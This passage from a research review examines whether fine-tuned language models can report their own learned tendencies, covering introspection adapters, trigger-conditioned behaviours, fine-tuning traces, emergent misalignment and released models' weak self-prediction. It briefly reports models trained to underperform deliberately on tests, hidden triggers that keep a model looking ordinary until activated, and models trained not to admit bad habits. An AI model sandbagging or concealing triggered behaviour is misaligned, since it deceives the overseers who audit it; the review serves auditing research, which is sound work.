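Shenoy and colleagues tested much smaller adapters. For Qwen3-14B, they trained a single fixed vector and added it at layer 20, which raised the share of correct reports to 2.38 times its starting level. The vector is the same whatever behaviour the model has, so it can't translate particular activations into particular descriptions, and the model's own later layers must do that. But if the starting level was below 10%, as in the experiment on model size, fewer than 24% of reports were correct even with the vector. A rank-1 adapter in one layer reached 68.9% of the full adapter's performance.

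Such single-layer adapters worked best near the middle of the network and worse in later layers. This fits Atkinson and colleagues' account, in which a mechanism for description must receive the information early enough to use it. *Leveraging Introspection for Alignment* describes a similar result from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Researchers injected concepts into Gemma 3 27B's activations, and the model became better at identifying them after the researchers removed directions linked to refusal and added a trained vector that contained nothing about the injected concept. False positives did not increase.

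Shenoy and colleagues also used the logit lens to look for signs of a report in a model that had learned to add a safety warning to every sentence but had no introspection adapter. When the model was asked about itself, words related to the behaviour ranked among the top words in its middle layers but faded before the final layers. With a rank-1 adapter, they lasted to the end and appeared in the answer. This suggests that the adapter strengthens something already present. However, this is a single example, and the comparison doesn't include a model without the behaviour. Words about safety might also turn up when an ordinary assistant describes itself.

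Another control tested whether the adapter only detects recent changes to the weights. The researchers started from a model that already had a hidden behaviour, fine-tuned copies of it to add new behaviours, and trained an introspection adapter to report only the new ones. When they applied this adapter to the starting model, the model reported the older behaviour in 8% of answers in one case and 10% in another, compared with 0% before. These rates are low, but the adapter had never been trained to report that behaviour, and every model used in its training shared it. If the adapter only interpreted differences from the starting model, it could not have produced these reports, because here there were no differences to interpret.

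Shenoy and colleagues conclude from results like these that the adapter brings out an existing ability instead of teaching a new one. They do not claim that it produces introspection in a strict sense.

The ability to report a learned tendency may have little to do with the self. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) kept a model frozen and trained only a small adapter that turns an activation vector into input the model can read. The vectors represented topics rather than tendencies of the model, and the training raised the share of topics it identified correctly from 1% to 94%. Light training can evidently enable a model to put many kinds of activations into words, so the small size of an introspection adapter is not evidence that the model attributes a behaviour to itself. The large improvement also shows that performance after training can be a poor guide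 to what a model does without it.

The adapter's own training also shapes what it reports. An introspection adapter applied to the original model often reports behaviours from its training set that the model doesn't have. When Shenoy and colleagues included many harmless roles in the training data, the adapter's correct reports of misaligned behaviours on AuditBench fell from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%. For two models trained to underperform deliberately on tests, the adapter mentioned this behaviour in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models without it. But it described the conditions for underperforming incorrectly, using terms from its training examples.

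The experiments suggest that a model can have information about a tendency even if it doesn't mention it. Both kinds of adapter made models describe behaviours they had not reported without one, and SAR's reports appeared only once the model had acquired the behaviour. The experiments are much weaker evidence about what happens when a model calls itself bold without any adapter. Researchers could study this with the method that Atkinson and colleagues used to compare choices with self-reports. They could take a model that already gives some correct reports and measure which parts of its fine-tuning contribute to them with and without the introspection adapter. If the same parts matter in both cases, the adapter is probably amplifying a mechanism that the model already uses.

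## Which data and which models favour self-report

After training on gambles, a Gemma model with 9 billion weights described itself as risk-seeking. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights learned to make choices on behalf of fictitious characters but could not describe the characters' preferences. The two experiments differed in their training data, the layers trained and the scoring method. Researchers have seldom varied one of these conditions while keeping the others fixed.

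### Tendencies that depend on a trigger

Betley and colleagues designed a version of the risk task in which the model learns to gamble only when the prompt contains a trigger, then tested whether the model reports having a trigger. Wang and colleagues repeated this with Gemma 3 12B, using four different system prompts as triggers. With either adapters or steering vectors, the model made the right choice almost every time on new problems, so it had learned the rule and not just memorised the examples. But its answers to questions about the trigger were worse than both the original model's and those Betley and colleagues had obtained.

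It is surprising that a steering vector could learn the choices at all, because Wang and colleagues added the same vector to the last token of every prompt, yet the model gambled only when the prompt contained the trigger. They propose an explanation based on attention, the part of a layer that lets one token collect information from earlier ones. The last token produces a query, and each earlier token produces a key and a value. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the last token receives.

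Suppose h is the activation at the last token, v is the added vector, and the matrix W turns activations into queries. Leaving out scaling steps, the match with a token whose key is k is

W(h + v) · k = Wh · k + Wv · k.

The first term is the match without the vector. The second depends on k, so a constant v can have different effects on prompts that contain different tokens. If Wv matches the trigger's key, the last token will attend strongly to the trigger in any prompt that contains it.

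For example, suppose a prompt has ten tokens that match equally well, so each gets 10% of the attention. Attention is proportional to e raised to the match. If the vector raises the trigger's match from 0 to 4, the trigger's share becomes e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or about 86%. Suppose the trigger's value pushes the model towards gambling with a strength of 1, and the vector pushes it towards safety with a strength of 0.5. The net push is then about 0.36 towards gambling when the trigger is there and 0.5 towards safety when it isn't.

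To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced the last token's queries in the steered model with those of the original model. When they did this in every layer, the trigger stopped working. The conditional behaviour therefore depends on the changed queries. However, the test doesn't show that the trigger's value already pointed towards risk, and they call the evidence preliminary.

If the explanation is right, it may also account for the missing self-report. The rule "gamble after this phrase" would arise only when the vector and the trigger occurred together, rather than exist as a single state inside the model, and a question about the model's habits doesn't contain the trigger. But the adapters failed too, and they could have used some other mechanism, so Wang and colleagues don't conclude that steering vectors are the problem.

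Naming a trigger should be harder than reporting that one exists, and the adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to name triggers failed on every test model. But it may be possible. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues, who trained models to state their own triggers even when the prompt did not contain them. A model may thus have the information without reporting it. Reliable reports would be especially useful here, because a model with a rare trigger behaves like an ordinary assistant until the trigger appears and, as *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* points out, no fixed set of tests can cover every possible trigger.

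### Training one layer or all of them

On the ordinary risk task, Wang and colleagues' single-layer adapters did as well as all-layer ones. On the Functions and Locations tasks, however, training all layers almost completely failed to produce out-of-context reasoning. With an adapter in a single early or middle layer, the model identified the function 3x + 2 with high accuracy. When the location was Tokyo, an adapter in one of layers 14 to 16 had some success.

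Wang and colleagues think training a single layer probably helps by avoiding overfitting. Their all-layer version adapted three matrices in each layer, nearly 140 in total, while the single-layer version adapted one. With that many adapted matrices, a model might learn which outputs go with a code name without connecting the name to any function it can describe.

The number of trained weights is probably not the whole explanation. A single-layer adapter has the same number of weights at any layer, but on Functions its accuracy was low in late layers. A late adapter might also have learned the function less well, and so had less to report. But the pattern resembles Atkinson and colleagues' finding that training early layers of Qwen3-14B gave more faithful reports than training late ones.

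All-layer training doesn't always prevent self-report, though. Models trained this way could self-report on all three tasks that Bozoukov and colleagues tested, and in the word game they did better than models with a single trained layer. GPT-3.5 also succeeded on Functions and Locations with OpenAI's own fine-tuning. The risk examples cover many invented scenarios, so the easiest way to fit them may be to use a general idea of risk, however many layers are trainable. A code name always stands for the same function, so a model has more opportunity to learn the pairs of inputs and outputs directly. Researchers could test this conjecture by saving checkpoints during all-layer training on Functions. If overfitting is the cause, the model might be able to define the function early in training and then lose the ability.

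### Uniform data and mixed data

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that training on uniform data can shift a model's activations even on unrelated text. To measure how much the shift reveals, Minder, Dumas and colleagues asked GPT-5 to work out what each of 33 models had learned. For each model, GPT-5 received words associated with the shift and text the model wrote when the researchers amplified the shift, and could send the model five prompts. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but no information about the shift.

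One of the 33 models learned a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning. The words associated with its shift included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and GPT-5 identified the preference without prompting the model. Training on data that never mentions a preference can therefore leave a trace that an outsider can read as a word. The study included only one such model because no other openly available one had a reliable preference.

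A self-report differs from a trace that an outsider can read, but both could depend on the same constant shift. If they do, training that removes the trace should also make self-reports less accurate. Minder and colleagues mostly removed the trace by mixing unrelated documents into the fine-tuning data. With equal numbers of fine-tuning and unrelated documents, GPT-5 could on average identify at most the general topic. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened the trace, but the models learned the false facts less well.

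Broader training seems to leave weaker traces. Models adapted to a whole subject area had weaker traces than models trained on a single false fact, but these were still partly readable. General chat training left almost none.

If recipes and news stories are mixed into a training set of risky choices, a model might gamble as often as before but no longer call itself bold. When every example is a choice, training doesn't penalise the model for representing risk all the time. With the mixed set, it does better by representing risk only when the prompt offers a choice. The format of the training questions would then act like a trigger, and "Are you cautious or bold?" doesn't have that format. Nobody appears to have asked models trained on such mixtures to describe themselves.

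Some evidence goes against this prediction. Turner and colleagues' models became broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, even when most of the training examples were good advice on other subjects. A tendency can evidently spread beyond its own subject despite mixing. Researchers could test whether the same is true of self-report by training copies of a model on the same gambles with different amounts of unrelated text, then comparing how quickly the choices and the self-descriptions weaken.

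### Tendencies that already have a name

A model trained on gambles can answer with a phrase that was common before its fine-tuning. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that describes its attitude to lotteries as "Risk-seeking". No such phrase describes a character who cares a great deal about a hotel's age, somewhat dislikes large rooms and is almost indifferent to noise. This difference may explain why a 9-billion-weight model could report risk-taking, while in Atkinson and colleagues' main experiments accurate reports of random preferences appeared only above 30 billion weights. Training on gambles may only have to activate a concept the model can already put into words, whereas training on random preferences may have to build a new description.

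The comparison is weak evidence for this hypothesis because the studies differ in too many other ways. The risk task requires one fact about one speaker, which every training example supports, while Atkinson and colleagues' task requires 500 weights, and each example provides evidence about only five of them. Atkinson and colleagues also trained all layers in their main experiments, while Bozoukov and colleagues' best-known result comes from a single layer chosen for its performance. However, Bozoukov and colleagues' all-layer adapters did equally well on risk, so the choice of layer can't explain the difference by itself.

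The scoring differs too. The risk questions mostly have two possible directions of answer, while Atkinson and colleagues calculated correlations. To compare the two scales, suppose a model knew only the sign of each weight and reported 100 or −100. For weights w spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation between w and its sign is the average absolute weight divided by the standard deviation:

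0.5 / 0.577 ≈ 0.87.

If the model got a fraction q of the signs right, and its errors were unrelated to the sizes of the weights, the correlation would be about 0.87 × (2q − 1). The early Qwen3-32B checkpoint's faithfulness, a correlation of 0.25, would then mean it got the sign right about 64% of the time. The same performance can therefore look close to chance when measured by correlation but moderately good when measured by the share of correct signs.

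Harmfulness is another trait that already has a common name. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that cause broad misalignment and then on data that reverse it. The misaligned models rated themselves as significantly more harmful than either the original or the realigned models did. A stock answer would not have risen and then fallen with training. But both rounds of training might have changed the model's vocabulary along with its behaviour. GPT-4.1 is also not a small model, so the result doesn't show that a familiar concept allows smaller models to describe their own tendencies.

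Reports can be imperfect even when the concept is familiar. "Ring" is an ordinary word, yet reports in Bozoukov and colleagues' word game were less accurate than those about risk. The number of possible answers may therefore matter as much as familiarity.

Atkinson and colleagues' task could separate these explanations. Researchers could give some characters a preference that has a name, such as frugality, with a large negative weight on price and small weights on everything else. Other characters would get an equally simple preference that has no common name, such as a large negative weight on a hotel's age. To rule out common sense as an explanation, half of the characters in each group would have the opposite preference. The same model would learn both kinds of preference from the same number of choices and report both as numbers. If the hypothesis is right, accurate reports of frugality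 should appear earlier in training, or in smaller models, than accurate reports of the unnamed preference.

### Why results on model size disagree

Larger models did better in several experiments. GPT-4 stated hidden facts more accurately than GPT-3.5, introspection adapters worked better in larger Qwen models, and only the largest Qwen model recovered faithful reports of random preferences. But in the figures Singh and colleagues list, GPT-4o's reports of its learned weights were barely more accurate than GPT-4o mini's. In *Strangers to Themselves*, the correlation between self-report and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for frontier models than for smaller ones.

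These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different abilities. A model has to learn the tendency, store it where it can affect a description, and put it into words. Introspection adapters help with the last step, so a gain with size may come from how well larger models store the tendency or respond to the adapter. *Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models could tell which tendencies were their own, using tendencies they already had. Its estimated difference of 0.02 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, and the researchers don't treat it as proof that size has no effect.

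The 14-billion-weight Qwen model described the preferences much better once Atkinson and colleagues trained only its early layers, so it was evidently large enough to describe them. The apparent threshold in the Qwen models is therefore not a fixed limit on what smaller models can do. It may partly reflect where training stores what models of different sizes learn.

From smallest to largest, the five Qwen models have 28, 36, 36, 40 and 64 layers, so the largest is also by far the deepest. More layers might give a model more steps in which to use a stored preference before it produces an answer. To separate the effects of size and depth, researchers would need models with similar numbers of weights but different numbers of layers.

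The smaller models might have done better with tuned training settings. Atkinson and colleagues used the same basic settings for all five sizes, and the 32-billion-weight model did much better after they tuned its settings. The size comparison also used only 32 of the 100 characters for evaluation. If reports were unrelated to behaviour, the average faithfulness would vary by about 0.5/√32, or 0.09, by chance. That variation is small enough to distinguish clear success from failure, but it doesn't include differences between repeated training runs.

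### Models after ordinary training

The tendencies of released models come from broad training on many kinds of text and feedback, not from training on thousands of gambles. *Strangers to Themselves* tested whether 12 configurations of such models, from six laboratories, could describe their own tendencies. When a model had only a description of a situation, its predictions of its own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what it did, compared with 0.16 when the same questions were about AI agents in general.

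This failure would mean little if the models all behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to report. To check, the researchers estimated how much of a model's behaviour was its own. If r is the correlation between the model's rates of behaviour and the average rates of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow, the share specific to the model is

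1 − (r/c)².

For example, if r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The share was only about 0.04 for accuracy on exam subjects, because models mostly find the same subjects hard. It was much larger for a test of demographic bias and for two tests in which the models acted as customer-service agents or did similar tasks with tools. On these three tests, self-report correlated with behaviour at −0.11, 0.01 and 0.08. The models therefore failed to predict their own behaviour even where there was a lot to know about themselves, although the outcome of a long interaction is hard to predict from a short description.

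More information helped models predict their own behaviour, but other readers could use it at least as well. Given a record of its own past behaviour, a model predicted its rates in other conditions with an average correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same record, reached 0.28. When models saw the exact test questions, their answers matched their own behaviour only slightly better than other models' behaviour (correlations of 0.27 and 0.25). The answers still predicted a little about a model's own behaviour that other models' behaviour did not (partial correlation of 0.12), but a model could achieve this by reading the questions well, without knowing anything about itself.

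*Strangers to Themselves* also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the recorded kind of behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. The improvement did not carry over to other evaluations. Plunkett and colleagues had reported wider gains, since training GPT-4o on correct reports also improved its reports of preferences that nobody had instilled. However, their test cases had the same format as the training examples, with different characters and products, while *Strangers to Themselves* looked for transfer between quite different behaviours.

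*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with people's ratings of their replies to ordinary requests. The correlation averaged 0.09 across five traits. One of these, guardedness, is close to the caution in the gambling case. Raters agreed relatively well about which models were guarded, but the models' own descriptions had a correlation of −0.14 with those ratings. With only 25 models, the confidence interval is wide (−0.49 to 0.16), so a weak positive relationship remains possible. Models described their verbosity somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.40, though this estimate was also uncertain.

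The questions in such studies may be too general. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as how carefully they meant to turn over cards in a game of risk. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy, while answers to broad personality questions predicted almost nothing about behaviour. But a model that has just stated an intention may simply act in line with it.

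In separate conversations, this relationship disappeared for most of the models. It did not hold for sycophancy, which depends heavily on the prompt, but it did hold for honesty and for implicit bias, which seems to be fixed by training. A learned tendency to gamble is also fixed by training, so this result is mildly encouraging for self-report. But a stable relationship can still be misleading. In the same-conversation test of implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers, with a correlation of −0.59.

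Ordinary training also teaches models a standard way to talk about themselves. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) compared 67 models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used a questionnaire with two scales, one for warmth and a sense of meaning, the other for distress, flaws and risky ambitions. Scores on the first scale rose in 62 of the 67 models, by an average of 0.20 on a range from 0 to 1, and the average score rose for all 11 developers. The models could not use a chat format before post-training, so part of the difference may come from how the researchers asked the questions.

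On the second scale, post-training had little effect on the average score. Before post-training, larger models attributed distress or flaws to themselves about as much as smaller ones did. Afterwards, they did so less, with a correlation of −0.42 between size and score. Many of the models that denied such states about themselves still expressed them when answering as a typical person. Plisiecki and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the effect of size needs confirmation.

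Their questionnaire measures how models present themselves, not whether the descriptions are true. Still, the results suggest another reason why model size could have opposite effects. A larger model might be better at forming a description of a bad habit but also be more strongly trained not to admit it. If so, researchers who ask only about undesirable tendencies could underestimate what large models can report. Questions about harmless preferences, such as those of fictitious characters, largely avoid this problem.

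The weak results for released models are compatible with the successes in narrow experiments, where fine-tuning gives a model one strong tendency. But those successes are poor evidence that a released assistant can describe habits it acquired from broad training.

### The conditions compared

The ratings in the last column are judgements about how well each comparison isolates the condition, and about whether it measured self-report directly.

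| Condition | Finding | Study | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency depends on a trigger | Near-perfect choices, but poor reports that a trigger exists | Wang and colleagues | Moderate: four triggers and two training methods, but one model, and Betley and colleagues obtained better reports |
| One layer or all layers | One layer worked on Functions and Locations where all layers failed; no clear difference for risk | Wang and colleagues | Moderate: the number of trained weights changed too |
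| Early or late layers | Training early layers gave more faithful reports | Atkinson and colleagues | Fairly strong for Qwen3-14B, untested for broad traits |
| Unrelated data in the mix | Traces of the training mostly disappeared | Minder and colleagues | Strong for traces, none for self-report |
| Familiar concept | A 9-billion-weight model reported risk-taking; reports of random weights usually needed over 30 billion | Bozoukov and colleagues; Atkinson and colleagues | Weak: task, training and scoring also differed |
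| Larger model | Better reports of random preferences, but no detectable gain for existing tendencies | Atkinson and colleagues; *Strangers to Themselves* | Mixed: the studies measured different abilities |
| Ordinary training | Self-descriptions fitted other models nearly as well as the model itself | *Strangers to Themselves* | Fairly strong for the nine behaviours tested |
| Post-training | Models described themselves as warmer, whoever developed them | Plisiecki and colleagues | Fairly strong for self-presentation, none for accuracy |
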